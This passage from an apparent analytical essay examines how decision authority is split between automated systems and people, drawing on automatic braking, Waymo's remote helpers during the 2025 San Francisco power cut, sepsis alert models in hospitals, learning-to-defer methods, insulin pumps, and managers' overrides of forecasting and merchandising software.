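Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response. Suppose the computer detects 95% of hazards and 98% of cases of inaction, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. The warning then prevents an accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.65, while automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. As long as some drivers fail to respond, braking prevents more accidents of this kind, however well the computer detects hazards and inaction.

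The drawback is that the car can brake unnecessarily when the computer detects a hazard that does not exist and correctly detects that the driver is not braking. A false warning is equally likely, but it only annoys the driver and makes later warnings less credible. False braking can cause a rear-end collision.

Another set of made-up numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose that the driver is not braking on a million occasions, that one in 1,000 of these is hazardous, and that the computer wrongly detects a hazard on one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Automatic braking would prevent about 280 more accidents than warnings would, but would cause about 980 needless stops. That is 3.5 needless stops for each extra accident prevented, which is worthwhile if most of the stops do little harm.

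Heavy rain could change every number in this calculation. If it made false detections ten times as common and real hazards five times as common, there would be about seven needless stops for each extra accident prevented, which would strengthen the case for leaving the decision to the driver. But if the rain also reduced the share of drivers who respond in time from 70% to 40%, the figure would return to about 3.5. As in Inagaki's take-off model, bad conditions alone do not determine who should decide.

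A computer can reduce false detections by waiting for more evidence, but this gives a driver who depends on a warning less time to react, so waiting suits automatic braking better than warnings. The model simplifies real driving by assuming that the two kinds of detection fail independently, whereas spray or darkness might affect both the cameras that watch the road and those that watch the driver. It also assumes that automatic braking will always prevent the accident once the computer has decided correctly.

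Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can block the lane change by briefly ignoring the driver's steering, which they call hard protection, or discourage it by stiffening the wheel so that a determined driver can still turn it, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents the most accidents in the model, but it blocks a safe lane change whenever the computer is wrong.

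In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection, even though the simulated computer made no mistakes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they failed to do, but resist one that prevents them from acting as they want. Soft protection, unlike hard protection, lets the driver overrule the machine. The UN regulation goes further than soft protection by letting a car suppress steering that would cause a collision.

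### Remote helpers

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, send a question to a remote helper when they are unsure how to proceed. The helper looks at the situation and suggests an answer, which the car can reject. Helpers do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

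The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistance workers are based in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped car. Most of the workers therefore take part in decisions without having override authority. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

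*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies' answers about remote help. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need it. Their average one-way delays between car and helper ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company gave a worst case of 500. No federal standard limits this delay. The companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper.

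These network delays are a small part of handover latency. A car may wait 0.3 seconds for a signal and then minutes for a person to become available, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

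The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, later reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and firefighters, police or other emergency staff removed at least two of these. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to city staff because its emergency hotline was also overloaded.

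The count of 1,500 is hard to reconcile with Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, which puts the San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars. It may count some cars more than once because they stalled repeatedly, but either way much of the fleet stalled.

The mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the roads. Waymo paused service on Saturday evening, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots a group at a time. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

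At first, some experts suspected that the outage had cut the mobile network between cars and helpers. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention a network failure. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also argued that a robotaxi has not reached a safe condition if it stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 would arguably be a more accurate classification for such a car, since it depends on a person to get out of trouble.

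Waymo responded by letting its cars decide more for themselves in outages. It began sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The confirmation requests had followed the scaling rule, since people made more of the decisions when the lights failed, but the change follows the inverse rule. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. They became outdated because the fleet had grown, much as trading thresholds did when exchanges left them unchanged while share prices rose.

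### Why the queue grew

A remote team is efficient because cars rarely need help at the same time. Suppose 50 helpers take one minute per request, so they can answer 50 a minute (these numbers are illustrative, not Waymo's). On a calm day, 10 requests arrive each minute, and every car gets an answer immediately. If the power fails and 80 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait about 12 minutes.

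Each helper still works as quickly and as well as before, so the wait comes entirely from the number of requests. A handover that took one minute on a calm day can take thirteen in a crisis. Even if the power returns after those 20 minutes and requests drop back to 10 a minute, the helpers need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

Waiting cars can also create new requests. Smith saw some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the outage, and warned that poor management of a queue can make delays spiral. If every 20 waiting cars in the illustration caused one extra request a minute, about 1,000 cars would be waiting after 20 minutes instead of 600.

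The scaling rule has a weakness wherever many machines share a few people, including in hospitals where software sends its alerts to the same few staff. Volatility often affects many machines at once, but the number of people available to help stays the same. A rule that works for a single car can therefore fail for a fleet, even if a person would improve every individual decision. Airliners and cars with a driver's seat avoid this problem because they have their own pilots or drivers.

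### More staff, triage and decisions for the whole fleet

Waymo could have employed more helpers. In the illustration, 80 would have prevented the queue, but on a calm day 70 of them would have nothing to do. According to Human Progress, a website on technology and living standards, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, 1,000 cars would have over 300 helpers instead of the 23 that Waymo's worldwide average implies. A team that size could absorb a large surge, but it would cost far more, and Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events would apply to most of its members on most days.

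Sharing helpers between cities is cheaper, since a power cut in San Francisco does not increase requests from Phoenix. This helps only while disruptions stay local and no city has too much of the fleet. If 1,000 cars in one city each sent a request every ten minutes, and each request took one minute to handle, 100 requests would arrive each minute, too many for Waymo's 70 helpers even with no requests from other cities.

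Triage means answering the most urgent requests first. Waymo told city officials at a hearing in March 2026 that it had created such a system. If 4 of the 80 requests a minute came from cars blocking an ambulance or fire engine, the helpers could answer those immediately. The queue would still grow by 30 a minute, but triage might prevent the worst delays. Triage depends on knowing which cars are blocking something important, and a car may not be able to tell. During the outage, city staff provided some of that information over a hotline that was also overloaded.

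Both replies have some merit. The right number of helpers depends on how often cars ask for help, and outsiders cannot work out that number while companies keep the rate of requests secret. The SFCTA reports that, at the hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or to say when it would have enough capacity. Senator Markey's office says he has announced a bill that would set standards for remote helpers' location, qualifications and network delays, and require companies to report on their use.

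People are more useful in an outage when they make decisions that cover many cars at once. The helpers repeatedly confirmed that a signal was dark because the power was out. One person could establish this and send it to the whole fleet, which is roughly what Waymo's update does. One person can also suspend the service, as Koopman recommended. People would then make fewer decisions about individual cars but keep control of the policy and the right to stop the fleet. The risk is that a mistake would reach every car, instead of just one as with the wrong answer about a school bus. A wrong rule about dark signals could affect thousands of crossings in an evening.

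### Later events in 2026

Robotaxis repeatedly had problems when conditions in the city changed. Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026) reported that over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and one caught fire after driving over a lit firework. Better remote advice would not have moved the cars that had run out of charge. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that by August Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and its cars kept meeting situations their software could not handle.

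On 18 November 2026 a storm flooded streets in the San Francisco area. This time Waymo acted earlier. It followed the forecast, reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, and paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

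Waymo's response to the storm applied a form of the scaling rule that does not need a remote helper for each car. People used a forecast to limit the fleet before the cars needed help, then used their right to stop it. Unlike a storm, which can be forecast hours ahead, a substation fire gives no warning. In a sudden outage or an earthquake, the cars would have to manage the first minutes by themselves and would need somewhere out of the way to wait.

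## Clinical decision support during the pandemic and after

Hospitals, like robotaxi companies, have few people to answer many requests from software, and the COVID-19 pandemic worsened this shortage in spring 2020. The pandemic was also a regime shift, because a new disease changed what patients' symptoms meant. Staff knew about the disease but the software had no data on it, so if the scaling rule works anywhere, it should work here.

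### The sepsis alerts that Michigan switched off

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system, estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when this estimate reached 6%, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. With such a low threshold, staff should expect many false alerts even when the model works as intended.

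In April 2020 the hospital turned off its sepsis alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to dataset shift, in which a model performs badly because the data it meets in use differ from the data used to develop it. COVID-19 also causes fever, so the pandemic changed how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis.

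Nurses noticed the problem first, because they were getting more alerts than they could handle. Between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its committee on clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the letter, decided to stop the model.

That handover latency is much longer than the seconds available to a pilot or driver. The hospital could tolerate the delay because the model only gave advice. Staff could ignore the alerts while the committee decided, although unwanted alerts still took up their attention. After the shutdown, they could watch for sepsis as they had before the software existed, so switching the model off was close to a safe holding state.

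### Alerts in 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 to find out whether other hospitals had the same experience. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
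|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Part of the change in the last column arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, well short of 21%. The other alerts came from patients who were in more danger, or from patients whom the model misjudged.

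Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot separate these two causes. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection.

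Either way, the extra alerts arrived when staff had the least time for them. If each took ten minutes to check, staff at each hospital would have spent almost three more hours a day on them. Larger hospitals generally had the clearest increases. The table also suggests that hospitals should monitor the share of patients with an alert. One week after the first case, this share had begun to rise, although the total number of alerts was still slightly lower than before.

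Michigan probably lost little by switching the model off, because it had performed poorly before the pandemic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes a test on the hospital's patients from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all patients. It caught only 7% of the sepsis patients clinicians had missed.

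A hospital with a better system would lose more by turning it off. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, which pooled 18 studies of deaths, found that sepsis alerts in emergency departments were associated with a 19% lower risk of dying. Departments that install alerts may also improve in other ways, so the alerts may not explain the difference. Still, the Michigan case is better evidence for a standing right to stop a model than for turning models off whenever a hospital gets busy.

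### Shifts that nobody complains about

Dataset shift often happens under ordinary conditions. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues list several examples in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to records software that stored the same measurements slightly differently. Another model, for hip fractures, had learned to rely on the brand and type of X-ray scanner. In a test of a skin cancer detection program, surgical marker ink on the skin changed its rate of correctly clearing harmless spots by up to 40%.

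A rule that gave doctors more authority in turbulent conditions would miss all three, because the wards were no more turbulent than before. It would also miss slow changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model built on patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 people admitted to intensive care, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms.

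Michigan's nurses noticed the shift in 2020 because it produced more alerts. If the shift had made the model miss more patients instead, there would have been fewer alerts, and the ward would have seemed calmer, as FirstEnergy's control room did after its alarms failed. A nurse is unlikely to notice one extra missed case in a hundred patients. Hospitals therefore need to check a model's predictions against what later happened to patients, as well as listening to staff.

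### Whether clinicians override well

Studies have found that doctors and nurses override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). Repeated alerts and heavy workloads cause alert fatigue, which resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents.

A high override rate may still be appropriate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model whose alerts were right 14.5% of the time, or about six false alerts for every true one. A clinician with perfect judgement would dismiss about 86% of them. A tired clinician who dismissed 86% at random would have the same override rate but would also dismiss about 86% of the true alerts. Distinguishing between the two requires someone to check whether individual decisions were correct.

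*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's recommendations for fluids and blood pressure drugs with the treatment that 6,928 past patients had received. The recommendations were better overall, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. Severe illness alone made no significant difference. The model was weak in cases where the right treatment was unclear, when doctors would most want help.

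The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment.

| How physicians decided | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 47.1% |
| With one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| With two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| With a list of options to avoid | 42.9% |
| If they had always followed the one recommendation | 31.8% |

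The physicians did much better than the advice they received. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different dose, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those that differed more from the recommendation. Some said that disagreeing with a recommendation made them think about the patient again. However, the difference between 56.3% and the 47.1% for unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that physicians could resist bad advice but not that the advice helped them. Physicians who received a recommendation, good or bad, also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided colleagues did.

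*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

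The order of the suggestions matters for the scaling rule. If a model works well for years before a new disease appears, its users learn to trust it before it starts to fail, as happened on a smaller scale in the experiment. The experiment's rate of wrong suggestions was higher than a hospital would normally tolerate, but a model might be wrong that often after a regime shift. The sepsis physicians did not start with a run of good suggestions, which may be one reason they were better at resisting wrong ones.

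When the model is better than the doctor, overriding it does harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians with access missed most of the possible gain. *Medical Economics* cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found teams of physicians and AI no better than the AI alone. Doctors need a way to tell whether the model is better than they are, and they can use a second program to try to find out.

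### Learning to defer

"Learning to defer" is a method for deciding, case by case, whether the model or the doctor should make a diagnosis. It works in three steps:

1. The diagnostic model gives a probability for each possible answer. The highest is its estimate of its own chance of being right.
2. A second component, trained on past cases with known answers, estimates the doctor's chance of being right on a case like this one.
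3. The system sends the case to the doctor if the doctor's chance is at least as high as the model's.

The doctor gets the case when the model's expected error is larger than the doctor's. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 800 look easy and 200 look hard (the numbers are invented). The model is wrong on 4% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and the doctor is wrong on 8% and 20%. The model alone would make 32 + 70 = 102 errors, and the doctor alone would make 64 + 40 = 104. If the model reads the easy X-rays and the doctor reads the hard ones, they make 32 + 40 = 72 errors, and the doctor reads only a fifth of the X-rays.

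This is a precise form of the scaling rule, with the difficulty of each case replacing environmental volatility. CoDoC (2023), an early medical system, used the model's confidence score. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) describes CoDoC as finding a range of scores within which the doctor should decide.

Most later tests used simulated doctors. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The standard method was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI alone and almost the same as the radiologists. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system had a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's opinion. The dataset is small, and the researchers had to pool several radiologists into one imaginary reader,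 so the gain may differ for an actual doctor.

### When the model stays confident

The method fails if the model is wrong about its own chance of being right. Suppose that a new illness arrives and that 200 of the 800 easy-looking X-rays now come from patients who have it. The model still reports a 4% chance of error on them, but it is actually wrong on 40%. The doctor is wrong on 20%. The system has no reason to send these X-rays to the doctor, so the errors are now:

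- 24 on the 600 familiar easy X-rays, which the model reads;
- 80 on the 200 X-rays of the new illness, which the model also reads;
- 40 on the 200 hard X-rays, which the doctor reads.

The total is 144 errors, compared with 128 if the doctor had read every X-ray. A system using the model's true error rate would have made 104. The doctor still receives exactly 200 X-rays, so they can't tell from the workload that anything has changed.

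In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to judge whether brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality and to rate their confidence. On scans from tumour patients, no model had a confidence threshold above which 5% or fewer of its answers were wrong. One model's stated confidence averaged 95%, but it missed more than half of the tumours and related abnormalities.

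On scans from healthy volunteers, one model met the 5% target without deferring anything, and another met a looser target of 20%. On the tumour patients' scans, the first model missed more than half of the abnormalities and the second missed nearly all of them. A hospital that tested its deferral rule on healthy people would have chosen some of the most dangerous models. All eight models were fairly small, with weights anyone can download. Larger models may therefore do better, but a hospital would still have to test them on its own patients.

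Wundram and Baumgartner trained deferral systems for glaucoma detection on a collection of about 101,000 eye photographs, then blurred some test images and added noise to others. On the noisy images, one learned system deferred cases that the model had right and kept those it had wrong. Some methods that measured the model's uncertainty directly performed better. On photographs from an unfamiliar camera, every model diagnosed so badly that the researchers saw no point in testing deferral.

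Deferral can go wrong even without an obvious shift. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that deferring uncertain cases could make performance on intensive care data substantially worse, even though the models scored well on standard measures. Outside medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite and similar data. Setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions improved accuracy at first, but as conditions moved further from the training data, the gain shrank to zero and then became a loss.

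### When the doctor changes too

Doctors' reliability also varies. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites this study and presents a system that estimates an expert's current reliability, partly from their recent results, and sends fewer cases to an expert whose accuracy is falling.

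Researchers tested an alternative to the standard method on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.792 with the standard method and about 0.837 with the alternative. They exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain on a real ward would probably be smaller.

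This is a good argument for the inverse rule on a busy ward, since exhausted doctors may do better with fewer cases. But Mou and colleagues assume that the patients stay the same while the doctor changes, and in spring 2020 both changed. A system that detected the doctors' fatigue but not the model's new errors would have given the model more cases just as it became less reliable. Mou and colleagues advise that experts should always be able to override the system. That would preserve the right to stop, but the tired expert would still have to notice the problem.

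Deferring to doctors can itself affect them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with severe breathing trouble, who might have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. For others, the system hid the wrong predictions and showed a message that it was deferring to them.

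| On conditions where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians may have assumed that a patient did not have a condition if the AI did not mention it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that this was not what silence meant. Missed treatments rose by only two points among clinicians who had used decision software before, compared with 13 among the rest. The groups also differed in age and training, so experience may not explain the smaller rise.

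A deferral rule that uses the doctor's ordinary error rate therefore overestimates the doctor's accuracy on deferred cases. In the X-ray example, if the doctor's error rate on those cases rose from 20% to 27%, the total number of errors before the new illness would be 86 instead of 72. Deferring would still be better than leaving every case to the doctor or the AI alone, but by a smaller margin.

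### Insulin pumps that returned control to their users

At home, people with type 1 diabetes have used a device that hands control back to them, often several times a week. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* dates the first commercial "hybrid closed-loop" system, the MiniMed 670G, to 2016. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a program adjusts the pump's background supply of insulin every five minutes. The user still has to enter meals. According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users had to prick a finger to calibrate the sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them to.

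The 670G left its automatic mode when glucose stayed very high, or when the program had been giving its maximum or minimum amount of insulin for hours. Before some of these exits, it held insulin delivery at a cautious fixed rate, called "safe basal", for up to 90 minutes. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in this system, recorded 1,194 exits. High glucose caused 359, and the limits on insulin delivery caused 338. Users caused 180 by turning off the automatic mode or suspending the pump, and 317 had no identified cause.

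It makes sense to involve the user when glucose stays high, because the tube that carries the insulin may be blocked, as happened 29 times in the trial, and the user can check and replace it. The user may also know about a snack they forgot to enter. But a program can reach its delivery limit without being wrong, and the user may then have to take over without knowing anything that would help.

Many users gradually relied less on the automation. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid closed-loop system. It ran in automatic mode an average of 78% of the time after four weeks, 69% after three months and 63% after six months. Ten of the children stopped using it. Frequent exits from automatic mode could explain this, but so could the daily chores of calibration.

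The manufacturer's later system, the MiniMed 780G, automates more of the work. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* lists changes including a revised algorithm, automatic extra doses to correct high glucose and a choice of glucose targets. Among 4,120 users in *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, the automatic mode ran 94% of the time and ended 0.9 times a week, and the system triggered fewer than half of these exits. These users differ from the Australian children in age and circumstances, so the new design may not explain all of the improvement.

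The remaining exits are better justified. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of the advanced system, found that the most common causes were users turning the automation off, missed calibrations and expired sensors. A program cannot dose safely without a valid glucose reading, and a person can supply one with a finger prick or a new sensor. But about a quarter of the exits came at night, when handover latency includes the time the user takes to wake up.

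## Whether people beat models after conditions change

Returning control from an insulin pump to its user can help if the user remembers a snack that nobody entered. The American psychologist Paul Meehl described this kind of human advantage in the 1950s. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula, because broken legs are too rare for it to include and this one will keep him at home.

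The scaling rule relies on this "broken-leg" argument, because a regime shift should produce facts that people know and a model lacks. However, Meehl mostly defended formulas and warned that people see such exceptions too often.

The more accurate a formula is, the more often a person must be right about exceptions for overrides to improve accuracy. Suppose the formula is right on 90% of ordinary evenings and always wrong when there is a genuine exception. Overriding it for a genuine exception gains one correct prediction. Overriding it for an imagined one loses 0.8 of a correct prediction on average, because the formula is right 90% of the time and the opposite prediction only 10%. Overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than 44% of them are for genuine exceptions. If conditions change and the formula is right on just 60% of ordinary evenings, overriding it for an imagined exception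 loses only 0.2, and overrides improve accuracy if more than one in six is for a genuine exception.

Volatility also makes a formula less accurate and therefore easier for people to beat. But a regime shift creates real exceptions to the formula, whereas most of the exceptions people see in wide swings around an unchanged pattern are imagined. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments in which forecasters saw patterns in random variation. Some kept adjusting forecasts even when a display showed that their changes were costing them money.

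Some model errors are obvious to people. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing programs that priced a textbook at $23 million and sold thousands of products for a penny. Almost anyone who saw those prices would have stopped the programs, whether or not the market was turbulent. Such cases support giving people a permanent right to stop a program, but not a rule that changes that right with conditions.

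### Managers who adjust demand forecasts

Companies with many products usually use software to forecast demand for each one, and managers then change a forecast if they expect something unusual, such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the managers' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy, and lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

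The 2006 version of the study gives typical errors for the three manufacturers and the retailer. The last column is for a very simple method, which predicts that sales will be the same as in the latest month or week.

| Median error when managers changed the forecast | Software | After the change | Same as last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
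| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |

The medians make the manufacturers' increases look better than they were on average, because a few were so badly wrong that the average error rose from 29% to 40%. The retailer's managers often confused the forecast with a decision about how much stock to hold, which probably explains much of their bias.

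Meehl's argument implies that good overrides should be large, since a decisive fact justifies a big change. The manufacturers' figures fit this. When managers raised the software's forecast by more than usual, demand exceeded the original forecast 74% of the time. For smaller increases, it did so 55% of the time, little better than chance.

Fildes and colleagues also compared products with steady and erratic sales, which is close to a direct test of scaling authority with volatility. The managers' changes helped more when sales were steady. This counts against the scaling rule, though the size of the change mattered much more than the steadiness of sales. Their measure of erratic sales, the standard deviation divided by the average, can't distinguish volatility from a regime shift, so a product whose sales permanently doubled would also score as erratic.

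Other results suggest that managers can recognise a change that has already begun. When they adjusted a forecast in the direction sales had just moved, the median error fell by 6 percentage points after a rise and 12 after a fall. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. The researchers suspect that the event the managers had in mind was often already affecting sales.

Managers also missed some changes. When the manufacturers didn't adjust the software's forecast, its average error was 60%, compared with 37% for the simple method. The software had the smaller median error, so its forecasts were usually fine but occasionally far off. Managers could have spotted some of these large errors from the latest sales figure.

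For the retailer, the simple method beat both the managers and the software, whether the managers had raised the forecast, lowered it or left it alone. A company that sees its managers improve on its software may therefore conclude that they need more authority, when it could gain more from better software.

### How quickly a program catches up

Some of the software in the forecasting study used variants of a method called exponential smoothing. After each week, the program moves its forecast part of the way toward the latest sales:

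new forecast = old forecast + *w* × (latest sales − old forecast)

Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a week until the offices across the street close, and then sells 60. If *w* is 0.2, the program forecasts 100 loaves in the first week after the closure, then 92, 86, 80 and 76. Over the months after the closure, it orders about 200 loaves too many. An owner who read the notice on the office door could order 60 from the start. With *w* equal to 1, the simple method in the table, the program would over-order only in the first week, and the owner's knowledge would save 40 loaves.

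In calm periods, a fast program is less accurate than a slow one. If sales vary randomly around a fixed level, the average squared error is 80% larger when *w* is 1 than when it is 0.2, because the program reacts too strongly to random swings. A person who reacts to each good or bad week makes the same mistake.

The owner's advantage is therefore largest at the start of a regime shift and shrinks as new data arrive. This favours transferring authority temporarily, and only to people who learn of the shift before it appears in the sales figures. An owner who learns of the closure from falling sales has the same information as the program.

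### Growing and declining products

The clearest comparison of changing and stable products comes from an experiment at a car parts retailer. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a tool that recommended which products to remove from stores. Merchants, the staff who choose what the stores sell, could overrule the tool and keep a product. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of the stores concerned and the merchants' decision in the rest.

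The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. Because the retailer assigned stores at random, this is stronger evidence than comparing managers who chose to override with managers who did not.

The result for growing products supports the scaling rule. A new part has a short sales history, and a merchant may know that the cars that use it are about to need repairs. The result for mature products is also consistent with the rule, because their past sales are good predictors of future sales. But sales of declining products are changing too, and the merchants did worse than the tool on those.

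A reluctance to drop products could explain all three results. The merchants overrode the tool by keeping products it would have removed, which tends to be right when sales are growing and wrong when they are falling. They may have understood growing products better, or they may have kept too much of everything. Fildes and colleagues found a similar optimism among forecasters, who were more often wrong when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it. Either way, a retailer could use the experiment by letting merchants override the tool only for growing products.

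### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies overrides in a more stable setting. Fifteen firms used an online test to help fill routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Half of all workers left within 99 days, so the researchers mainly measured how long each person stayed.

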